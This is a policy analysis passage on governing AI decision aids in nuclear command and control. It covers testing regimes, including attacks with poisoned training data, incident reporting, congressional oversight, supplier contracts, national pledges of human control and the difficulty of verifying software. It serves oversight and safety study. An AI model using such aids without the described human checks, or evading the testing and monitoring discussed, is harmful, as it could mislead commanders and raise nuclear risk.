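The assessment would have three main parts. Testers would measure how often a model invents false content, using data from the setting in which officers would use it. They would measure how much operators deferred to the model when tired, distracted or under pressure, which is especially valuable because ordinary laboratory tests use rested volunteers. They would also attack the model and its operators with known methods, such as poisoned training data.

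The proposal would also give DARPA and the AI office a place on the Nuclear Weapons Council or one of its subcommittees. Senior defence and energy officials coordinate work on the arsenal through the council, which can create a subcommittee without a change in the law. This would involve people who understand AI before the council approves a military requirement. The proposal does not give any assessor an explicit veto.

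The European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* is addressed to every state with nuclear weapons. It combines recommended practices, training, regular assessments and public pledges. It recommends that states use new technologies in NC3 only where they have tested them thoroughly, keep backup systems and manual procedures, and conduct fail-safe reviews. Each recommendation comes with open questions, such as whether a state has measurable signs of overreliance on a system and what would trigger an audit of an automated decision.

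Those two questions could expose a gap, because an honest official would have to name the signs and the triggers. Many of the other questions are about how comprehensive or effective a practice is, and an official could answer "very". A government that refused all foreign inspectors might still work through the list in private, so the list may reach more states because it is a weak check.

The Arms Control Association has put more emphasis on limits that governments cannot easily abandon. Daryl Kimball's 2026 article called for binding human control over nuclear use and for automated firebreaks against escalation. In September the association invited Shanahan, the cyber policy scholar Herb Lin and the former State Department official Matthew Sharp to speak at its event *Mitigating the Risks of AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026).

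| Proposal | What it asks for | From whom | How anyone would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | Independent, periodic reviews that include AI | Each nuclear-armed state | Reviewers report to their own government; the US Congress can demand a briefing |
| Federation of American Scientists | A standard risk assessment and AI expertise on the Nuclear Weapons Council | The Pentagon, STRATCOM and the warhead agency | The AI office and STRATCOM assess each system; no outside checker |
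| European Leadership Network | Good practices, training, assessments and pledges | All nuclear-armed states | Each state answers its own questions |
| Arms Control Association | Binding human control and firebreaks | Governments | Testers could try to trigger a firebreak; no agreed test for human control exists |

The proposals largely complement each other. A country could use the federation's assessment to decide whether a particular aid is ready, and a later fail-safe review to check whether the assessors had been too lenient. The European questions would suit a country that has neither.

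### Learning from near misses

A rare fault may look like bad luck to each command that encounters it. If an aid makes a certain dangerous error once in 5,000 uses, and ten commands each use it 1,000 times a year, each command would see the error about once in five years. If all ten pooled their reports, they would see about two cases a year and might notice what the cases had in common.

The incident repository in the Senate committee's text would allow this, but it is still a proposal, and much would depend on what counts as a near miss. Staff may see no reason to report a bad recommendation that an officer rejected, because nothing went wrong, yet the rejection is the best early evidence of a fault. A repository should therefore collect seriously flawed recommendations that people rejected as well as those that did harm. It also needs a count of total uses, since five errors in 50 uses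 are much more alarming than five in 50,000.

People report more problems when it is safe to report them. In American civil aviation, NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the regulator and removes names before sharing them. A nuclear equivalent could be run outside STRATCOM, by staff with security clearances who share the lesson from each report without identifying the officer who made it. It would need an exception for deliberate misconduct.

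### Congress and secret programmes

Legislators can refuse to fund a system, which gives them a stronger veto than any reviewer has, but they can use it only if they know the system exists. Sensitive military projects can become special access programmes, which restrict information more tightly than ordinary classification. The law lets the defence secretary limit reports on some of these programmes to the chair and senior minority member of each of the four defence committees, eight people in all. It is not publicly known whether any nuclear AI aid is in such a programme.

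Eight busy politicians could not evaluate a model from a briefing by its advocates. They would need someone with the clearance and technical knowledge to examine the test results and speak to dissenting engineers. The GAO, Congress's audit office, did comparable work on NORAD's warning computers in the 1980s. A small permanent team there could inspect AI aids and tell the committees plainly what it found, for example that a model had failed under jamming but was approved anyway.

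The Nuclear Threat Initiative wanted Congress to contribute to the 2022 act's review, follow its progress and support its main results. A useful next step would be an annual public count of recommendations accepted, rejected and carried out. The count would show whether the Pentagon was acting on the advice, and it would not disclose any weakness in a weapon.

### Supplier contracts and the Anthropic dispute

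Many of the checks described so far depend on a private firm's cooperation, and the time to secure it is before the armed forces depend on the product. A contract for a nuclear planning aid could require the supplier to:

- let cleared testers examine the weights and training records on a secure computer
- keep the approved version unchanged until the command accepts another
- report serious faults within a fixed number of days, even if another customer found them
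- preserve retired versions so that investigators can replay old recommendations

Suppliers may also want contracts to limit what the customer does. Anthropic kept its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance when the Pentagon demanded "any lawful use" of the company's models. In February 2026, Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that could endanger military systems. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

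The Pentagon held that the law and its own rules, not a company, should determine how it uses what it buys. Officials also denied planning either of the uses that Anthropic had excluded. A good democratic argument for this position is that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. A supplier that could withdraw permission during a war would also be a single point of failure.

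Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for weapons that select and strike targets without human involvement, and that the law had not kept up with what AI makes possible in surveillance. A supplier knows things about its product that a customer may not, and "any lawful use" is a weak limit where the law has gaps. For example, existing law would allow AI to rank nuclear targets with very few conditions.

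A win for either side would not settle how to use AI in nuclear targeting. An aid that ranks sites for a colonel is not a fully autonomous weapon, so Anthropic's restriction on such weapons would not have excluded it. Contracts are also a poor way to set lasting public rules, because the parties can renegotiate them in secret and the government can switch to a less demanding supplier. They work much better for practical matters such as access for testers. The two sides' interests overlap here, since the Pentagon wants assurance that a supplier will not change a model without permission, and testers need that assurance too.

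### One aid from proposal to withdrawal

Suppose STRATCOM wants the aid described earlier, which scores 400 enemy sites and shows the top 50 sites to 60 planners. The steps below combine existing powers with some that Congress or the Pentagon would have to create.

| Gate | Who may say no | On what evidence | Does the power exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A board outside the planning staff | Harm from an unnoticed error, time to check and ease of reversal | No public rule requires it |
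| Contract | The contracting officer | The supplier refuses access, fixed versions or fault reports | Yes, but the terms are negotiable |
| Technical test | Independent verifiers | Error rates in each condition; signs of tampering | For nuclear critical software, not for advice |
| Trial with planners | The director of operational testing | Planted errors that the planners miss | Depends on whether the office oversees the aid |
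| Nuclear safety | The Air Force Safety Center | Any route by which the aid could affect an Air Force nuclear weapon | Yes, for software within its rules |
| Approval | A named senior official; Congress through the budget | All earlier results, including dissent | Congress has its power; Gillibrand's bill would require the official's approval |
| Change | The offices that approved the affected part | New fingerprints and test results | For certified items |
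| Withdrawal | Any planner can suspend use; the commander can end it | A serious error, an unexplained change or an expired approval | No public rule for a stand-alone aid |

At the first gate, the board might approve the aid for peacetime planning only, because planners then have weeks to check each site. The supplier accepts the contract, and verifiers give the aid 10,000 simulated target lists, each with one hospital that looks like a command bunker. The aid ranks the hospital in the top 50 on 300 of the lists, or 3%.

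The director's team then tests the planners. At the end of a night shift, the planners miss 36 of 60 planted hospitals, or 60%. If they miss the same share in real work, about 1.8% of lists (0.03 × 0.6) would leave the office with a hospital on them. In the same exercise without the aid, the staff let a hospital through on 1% of lists. The director rejects the aid because it makes the whole process worse, even though the model is usually right.

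The supplier repairs the model, and the verifiers test it on new lists that the supplier's engineers have not seen. The aid now makes the error in 50 of 10,000 cases, which gives a combined rate of 0.3%. Even if the planners relied on the aid so heavily that they caught none of its errors, the rate would be 0.5%, half the rate without the aid. This time the director agrees. The Safety Center confirms that the aid has no connection to a weapon, and the senior official approves it for one year.

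Eight months later, a planner finds a school near the top of a list and suspends the aid. Investigators learn that a database update removed the dates from thousands of entries, and that nobody filed an impact statement because the model itself had not changed. The commander withdraws the aid.

Strike options that planners built with a decision aid remain in the war plan after the aid is switched off. If the aid relied on a faulty database that listed a school as a target, an order withdrawing only the software would leave the school on the target list. Staff also have to use the decision records to find every option that depended on the database, and mark those options as doubtful until they have checked the targets by another method.

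### Is this too slow?

Supporters of faster adoption can point out that these checks take time and that commercial models improve every few months. If approval took six months, and testers started on the newest version each time they finished, the version in use would always be between six months and a year old. A rival with fewer rules could use a better one. In his January 2026 memo, Hegseth similarly treated slowness as a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

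Delaying an update can also do harm. If a new version would reduce the share of lists with serious errors from 1% to 0.3%, and planners produced 100 lists during a six-month delay, an average of 1 list would contain a serious error, compared with 0.3 under the new version. A security repair may be even more urgent, because an enemy may already know about the flaw.

In peacetime nuclear planning, saving time by skipping tests of AI decision aids is not worth the risk. A state whose submarines can survive an attack can still retaliate if its target list takes another month. A rival that skips the tests may get a newer model but also more mistakes, some of which would mislead its own leaders. Without testing, neither country would know whether its latest version was an improvement.

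Much of the delay is also avoidable. Testers can prepare their cases before a new version arrives and run the automated ones overnight. The Department of the Air Force already tells program offices that frequently update less critical nuclear software to automate their repeat tests. If the tests take too long for the release schedule, the offices should add resources rather than drop tests. A two-thirds cut to the testing office would instead reduce the resources for testing, and people might then cite the resulting delays as a reason to test even less.

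Pressure to bypass the gates would be greatest in war. A commander might have good reason to want an untested aid if the approved one had failed and the manual process could not keep up. A rule that allowed no exceptions would probably fail then. A safer rule would let the defense secretary personally waive a named test for 30 days, with written notice to the defense committees and a warning on every list the aid produced. Planners would still have to recheck those lists when the waiver ended.

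## What nuclear-armed states have promised and what could be verified

American offices can reject an American AI decision aid. A faulty Russian or Chinese aid could also start a nuclear war, and the United States has only those governments' promises to rely on. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly supported human control over nuclear weapons. Their promises cover different things, and no foreign inspector checks whether they keep them.

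### Control over the decision, or over everything behind it

In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a paper to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) promising "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower statement, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

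Suppose software assesses a missile warning, drafts the strike options and writes the briefing, and a president then picks an option. This would satisfy the Biden-Xi statement, but it would break the three-power promise unless people also controlled the assessment, drafting and briefing.

The table compares the main national wordings, taken from the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (last reviewed in July 2026).

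| State | Public wording | Decision aids it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop, in all cases, for "informing and executing" presidential decisions to start or stop nuclear use (2026) | Aids for warning, planning, advice and communications |
| Britain | "Human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times (2022), and the three-power promise | The same, through the three-power promise |
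| France | The three-power promise, cited again in 2026 | The same |
| China | The 2024 statement with Biden; "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" (2025) | Software that would make the launch decision or operate a weapon |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgment play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (2026, unofficial translation) | Possibly all nuclear aids, but "decisive" may exclude most of their work |
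| India | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" (2026) | Aids that would make such decisions, perhaps including when to raise the alert level |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Aids that would make the decision to use the weapons |

The table omits Israel and North Korea because Su and colleagues found in October 2025 that neither had taken a clear official position on AI in nuclear forces. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so it would be hard for it to promise to control them. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system for those forces. The law does not specify whether "automatic" means by software or under standing orders to officers.

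#### How far the American promise extends

The American promise covers more kinds of decision aid than most others, but it sets a modest standard, because a human in the loop does not necessarily have full control.

The history of the American promise also gives reason to doubt that officials interpret it broadly. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former White House official Chris McGuire recalls suggesting in mid-2021 that the United States promise not to use AI for nuclear decision-making. Pentagon staff found the idea odd, and McGuire thinks it got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review almost because they had larger matters to argue about. He considers it "profoundly wrong" to summarise the idea as "no AI in NC3". He wants AI throughout the network, with only the decision on nuclear use reserved for the president. His interpretation is close to the Biden-Xi wording, although the American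 text also covers "informing and executing". A foreign government can't safely assume that the promise covers more than this when a person who helped to start it interprets it so narrowly.

In 2022, the American commitment to keep a human in the loop applied to "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The American report to the 2026 NPT conference left those words out. The new version might be broader, because it is no longer limited to critical actions, or weaker, because one person somewhere in the process could be enough to satisfy it. The Arms Control Association treats it as a reaffirmation of the old policy, which is probably what the administration intended.

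Governments have not fully explained which actions count as "critical", according to Su and colleagues. This makes the promise hard to apply to software that picks a path for the launch order. The software's work is critical in the ordinary sense, because it helps to execute the president's decision and a bad choice could prevent an order to stop from getting through. But nobody could approve each path in time, which is why Maj. Gen. Neuman wanted AI to do it. To keep its promise, the United States would have to count whoever supervises the network as the human in the loop.

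The Biden-Xi statement has a different gap, because "the decision to use nuclear weapons" could refer only to the first decision. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official on the National Security Council staff, told ChinaTalk about a possible future in which a president approves "option 1A" and autonomous weapons then find their own targets. McGuire thought that once a nuclear war had begun, AI might make some of the later decisions to use weapons. The American promise deals with this better because it also covers carrying out decisions.

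None of these promises clearly covers an aid for conventional targeting that lists a dual-capable launcher, or the chatbot behind the false report about the Chinese ship. They may still cover many aids. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Daryl Kimball quotes STRATCOM's commander as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to" the command's mission of interpreting vast streams of data. Some of that work presumably informs nuclear decisions, but the command has not published an account of where people control it.

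### What governments have agreed together

The Biden-Xi statement is the only joint US-Chinese text on the subject, and neither country signed anything. Vaddi calls it a success to "get the same sentence on two readouts of a meeting", but would not call the statement an agreement. The Arms Control Association's July 2026 list contains no newer statement by Presidents Trump and Xi, and reports no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states about how to apply or enforce the principle.

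A wider group of countries endorsed the three-power wording at a 2024 summit in South Korea on responsible military AI. The summit's legally non-binding outcome document, the *Blueprint for Action*, calls human control over actions that inform or execute nuclear decisions "especially crucial". The Arms Control Association lists the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan as endorsers, but not China, Russia or India. Pakistan therefore supported a broader principle at the summit than in its own statement.

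The 2026 NPT review conference could have turned separate national promises into a common one. The United States, France and Russia each described their policies in national reports. But the conference ended in May without an agreed outcome document, even though its chair had reduced the draft to the treaty's most basic principles, according to Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. An agreed document would in any case have done little to bind India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which Su and colleagues class as outside the treaty.

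#### The General Assembly's resolution

States without nuclear weapons have gone further at the United Nations. In 2025 Mexico proposed the first General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, as Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* records. The assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations.

In its non-binding resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" this control and stating that the systems will not start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. It also asked these states to voluntarily tell other governments how they carry out the policies, without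 prejudice to national security. "Operationalizing" is the most useful word in the resolution, because a government could not operationalize human control without saying which functions people control and how.

The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against the resolution. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that all nuclear weapons states either opposed it or abstained, so China must have abstained. India and Pakistan must have too, if RSIS counts them as nuclear weapons states.

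The three governments with the widest promise thus opposed a resolution that asked for something similar and cited the British and French promise in its preamble. They may have objected to its demand for control over whole systems, because they had promised control only over "critical" actions. The American delegation explained its vote against a companion resolution on military AI in general by warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, considers the American vote on the nuclear resolution consistent with that view.

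The assembly put the subject on its agenda again for the session that opened in September 2026. In November, Mexico's foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, was still promoting the initiative. He said its purpose was to ensure that humans always take part in a decision to use weapons of mass destruction (Luna, *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*, 2026), but the resolution covers more than the decision to launch. The UN had meanwhile announced a separate initiative on military AI (ABC News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, 2026).

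On 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons also called on nuclear-armed states to keep these weapons under human control. 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. RSIS sees the 2025 resolution as an important platform for continuing talks. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* gives more weight to rivalry and to the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. The votes and the boycott support ORF's view.

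### Russia's objection to undefined terms

In comments to the UN in December 2024, Russia accepted human control over weapons that use AI as "an important constraint". But it opposed putting several terms common in these debates into international agreements, including "meaningful human control" and "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability". According to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, the secretary-general based a report on views collected from governments and published those views in an annex.

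As the Arms Control Association summarises it, Russia's complaint is that the terms lack a clear definition in international law. The argument seems to be:

1. If an agreement uses a term without a clear definition, each government can interpret it to suit itself.
2. International law does not clearly define these terms.
3. So agreements should not use them.

"Predictability" can be technical or operational. One government could call its planning aid predictable because of its test results, and another could reply that the aid's proposals keep surprising the officers who use it. Nobody could settle the dispute, because the two governments would be using the word in different senses.

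Governments can define a term in the agreement that uses it, so the conclusion does not follow. Arms control treaties often contain long lists of such definitions. Negotiators on autonomous weapons faced a similar problem, and in September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

Russia's promise of a "decisive role" for human judgment also fails Russia's own test, because international law does not define that term. If an undefined term is acceptable in a national promise but not in an agreement, Russia should be willing to help define it.

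An agreement on nuclear decision aids could use definitions like these:

- An aid is *predictable* if its owner has listed the conditions in which staff may use it and measured its error rate in each, to within an agreed margin.
- It is *reliable* if it completes an agreed share of its tasks in those conditions without failing.
- It is *traceable* if investigators can find the inputs, versions, settings, output and people behind any recommendation within an agreed number of hours.
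- It is *explainable* if trained officers who see only the normal display, and have only the normal time, can find an agreed share of planted errors.

Each definition leads to a test that an aid can fail. The last test is the least satisfactory, because officers might find errors in the aid's recommendation from their own knowledge rather than from the explanation. To check for this, testers could compare officers who saw the explanation with officers who saw only the recommendation.

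"Human control" needs a definition too. Negotiators could start from a 2024 UN report on autonomous weapons, summarised by Su and colleagues, which lists what operators should be able to do: exercise judgment; limit the system's tasks, targets, area and duration; change its objectives; and interrupt it. For decision aids, operators would also need to be able to see what the software left out.

Definitions would answer the legal objection, but Russia might still refuse, as the talks on autonomous weapons suggest. Two months after agreeing on a definition, governments committed to developing regulations by 2028, but Russia's opposition weakened the outcome, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) adds that American and Russian opposition left open whether any rules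 would be legally binding.

### Why a rival cannot check the software

Even a well-defined promise may be impossible to verify. Vaddi observes that a government would need to understand how the other side's armed forces use AI, which both sides keep secret. Saltini and Pan conclude that there is no simple way to verify promises of human control.

Software is harder to verify than weapons mainly because people can change it quickly and out of sight. Suppose a treaty required countries to store warheads apart from their missiles, and that putting them back took twelve hours. If satellites passed overhead every three hours and noticed the work 70% of the time, the chance of missing it on all four passes would be

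0.3⁴ = 0.0081

or less than 1%. Now suppose the treaty also banned learned models from filtering missile warnings. Staff could replace a banned program with a permitted one in five minutes, and no satellite would see it. If inspectors had to give an hour's notice, a cheating country would pass every inspection, however many there were.

Inspectors stationed permanently in the warning centre might detect the change. No nuclear-armed state is likely to let them in, because the inspectors would also learn how to deceive the centre's sensors.

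Fingerprints of the kind used in tamper-evident logs could give limited assurance. A country would send its rival the fingerprint of each model it approved for nuclear use, while keeping the model secret. After an incident, the country could give a copy of the model to an agreed investigator, who would check whether it matched the fingerprint. A match would prove that nobody had altered the copy since the country sent the fingerprint, but not that the warning centre was running that model during the incident. A country with something to hide could also refuse to hand over the copy, so the method is most useful to a country that wants to prove it made an honest mistake.

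### Measures that rely less on inspection

Governments could make several commitments without letting a rival inspect their software. These commitments differ in how much a rival could observe and in whether a country would benefit from keeping them even if its rival did not.

**Declarations of policy** are the easiest commitments to make and the hardest to check from abroad. They can still have an effect at home. STRATCOM repeated the "informing and executing" wording to Congress in 2025, and Senator Schiff's bill would put it into law. If the bill passed, a rival could read the statute and follow the hearings. This works much less well in a country whose legislature cannot question its generals. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad principle into "operational safeguards". A declaration could begin to do that by specifying, for example,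 whether software may dismiss a missile alert before a person sees it.

**Exchanges on testing** would let specialists compare methods without revealing results. They might discuss how many independent trials a warning aid needs, or how to measure whether tired officers defer to it. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, recommended that unofficial experts discuss such technical matters while governments held bilateral talks on human control. A country could describe tests and never run them, but it has its own reasons to run them because it also wants to avoid false alarms. Its rival is also safer if the tests work, so the exchange can help both sides even without verification.

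**Joint exercises** have an unofficial precedent. Saltini's project brought together experts from all five NPT nuclear-weapon states for two tabletop exercises, in which they talked through how a crisis might escalate or calm down if one side believed its adversary had put AI into nuclear command. Officials could do the same with imaginary countries. For example, officers from two armed forces could receive a message blaming approaching aircraft on a false AI report, then discuss what would make them believe the message. Participants might conceal how they would really respond, but each side could at least learn which of its explanations the other found implausible.

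**Incident notification** has an official precedent. A 1971 agreement requires Washington and Moscow to tell each other immediately if their warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, if either could create a risk of nuclear war. A similar US-Chinese agreement could cover military movements caused by false information. In the incident with the Chinese ship, American commanders could have told Beijing that the aircraft had set out because of a mistaken report and were turning back.

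China could have checked part of that message by watching the aircraft, but not the explanation, and an attacker might send the same message to gain time. A government might also hide an embarrassing mistake. Its strongest reason to admit one is fear that the other side will shoot, so notification is most likely to work when the danger is obvious to both sides.

#### Limits on arrangements that others can see

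Storing warheads apart from missiles is much easier to verify, as the satellite example suggests. It gives people hours to discover an error before anyone can launch, though it does not control the software. Su and colleagues think the risk of relying on AI-generated warnings could give governments an opening to discuss launch-on-warning postures, in which a country is ready to fire before incoming missiles land.

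Current trends are unfavourable. Su and colleagues quote a retired Chinese missile officer who put China's reaction time at "within a few minutes". They also cite reports that India keeps some missiles in sealed canisters that let crews fit the warheads in advance. A satellite can't see inside a canister, so inspectors would have to visit. Satellites can't check submarines at sea either, so an agreement might have to leave them out.

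Separate storage creates its own danger. If one country began to remount its warheads in a crisis, its rival would see the work and might do the same, or attack before it was finished. Countries with submarines that can survive an attack could accept this risk more easily, because they would not need to finish first. Smaller nuclear powers without such forces have more reason to refuse separate storage.

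### Numerical limits and a project to find common ground

Saltini and Pan want the United States and China to agree first that AI should not raise the risk of nuclear war, then to set a numerical limit on the risk of an accidental launch. They take the idea of a limit from civil nuclear power, where American regulators had set a benchmark by 1986 that large releases of radioactive material from reactor accidents should happen less than once in a million years of operation. Such a limit would apply to any technology, so a country could meet it by restricting AI, adding human checks or keeping its old computers.

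The comparison does not hold for enforcement. Civil regulators can enter a reactor and examine its records, but a rival state would have to judge the risk of accidental launch from outside. By the rule of three, 50 years without such a launch is compatible with a risk of up to about 6% a year, far above the suggested limit of one in 10 million. Saltini and Pan accept that governments may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. Trying to calculate it could still show a country which of its own safeguards is weakest.

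Saltini earlier proposed a stricter measure, a moratorium on putting high-risk models, such as large language models, into NC3. A scoring system would identify which models were high-risk. The moratorium would be easier to explain to the public than a probability, but a rival could not verify it either. Experts in Saltini's project reported that all five states saw value in AI for early detection and decision support, which would make a broad moratorium hard to negotiate.

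Perry World House has started a project to identify measures that China, different political leaders in Washington and other nuclear powers might accept. It doubts that the old model of superpower treaties will work among three nuclear peers. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The centre is more hopeful about AI, where concern about the technology has already created some momentum for cooperation.

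The project acknowledges the familiar difficulties of finding shared interests, trusting the other side to comply and overcoming opposition at home. AI adds to these difficulties because it changes quickly, private companies develop much of it, and governments do not want to restrict a technology before they know what it can do for them.

Perry World House argues that these extra obstacles are often overstated. Armed forces absorb new technology slowly, in its view, so an agreement reached now would apply to capabilities that will still be developing for years. It also argues that private development can help, because the standards and tests for commercial models are partly public and negotiators can refer to them without exposing secret programmes. The argument about private development is stronger than the one about slow adoption. Maven's user base doubled to more than 100,000 within 2026,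 so at least one military organisation can absorb AI quickly. Nuclear commands may move more slowly, but decision aids used by conventional forces can cause a nuclear crisis even if nuclear commands have not adopted any.

The reluctance to give up flexibility is probably the hardest of the new obstacles, and it favours measures that do not restrict the technology. A notification agreement would not limit the use of software or require a definition of AI. A government that sent aircraft towards a rival's ship because of a false report would have to disclose the error, whether a chatbot or an analyst wrote the report.
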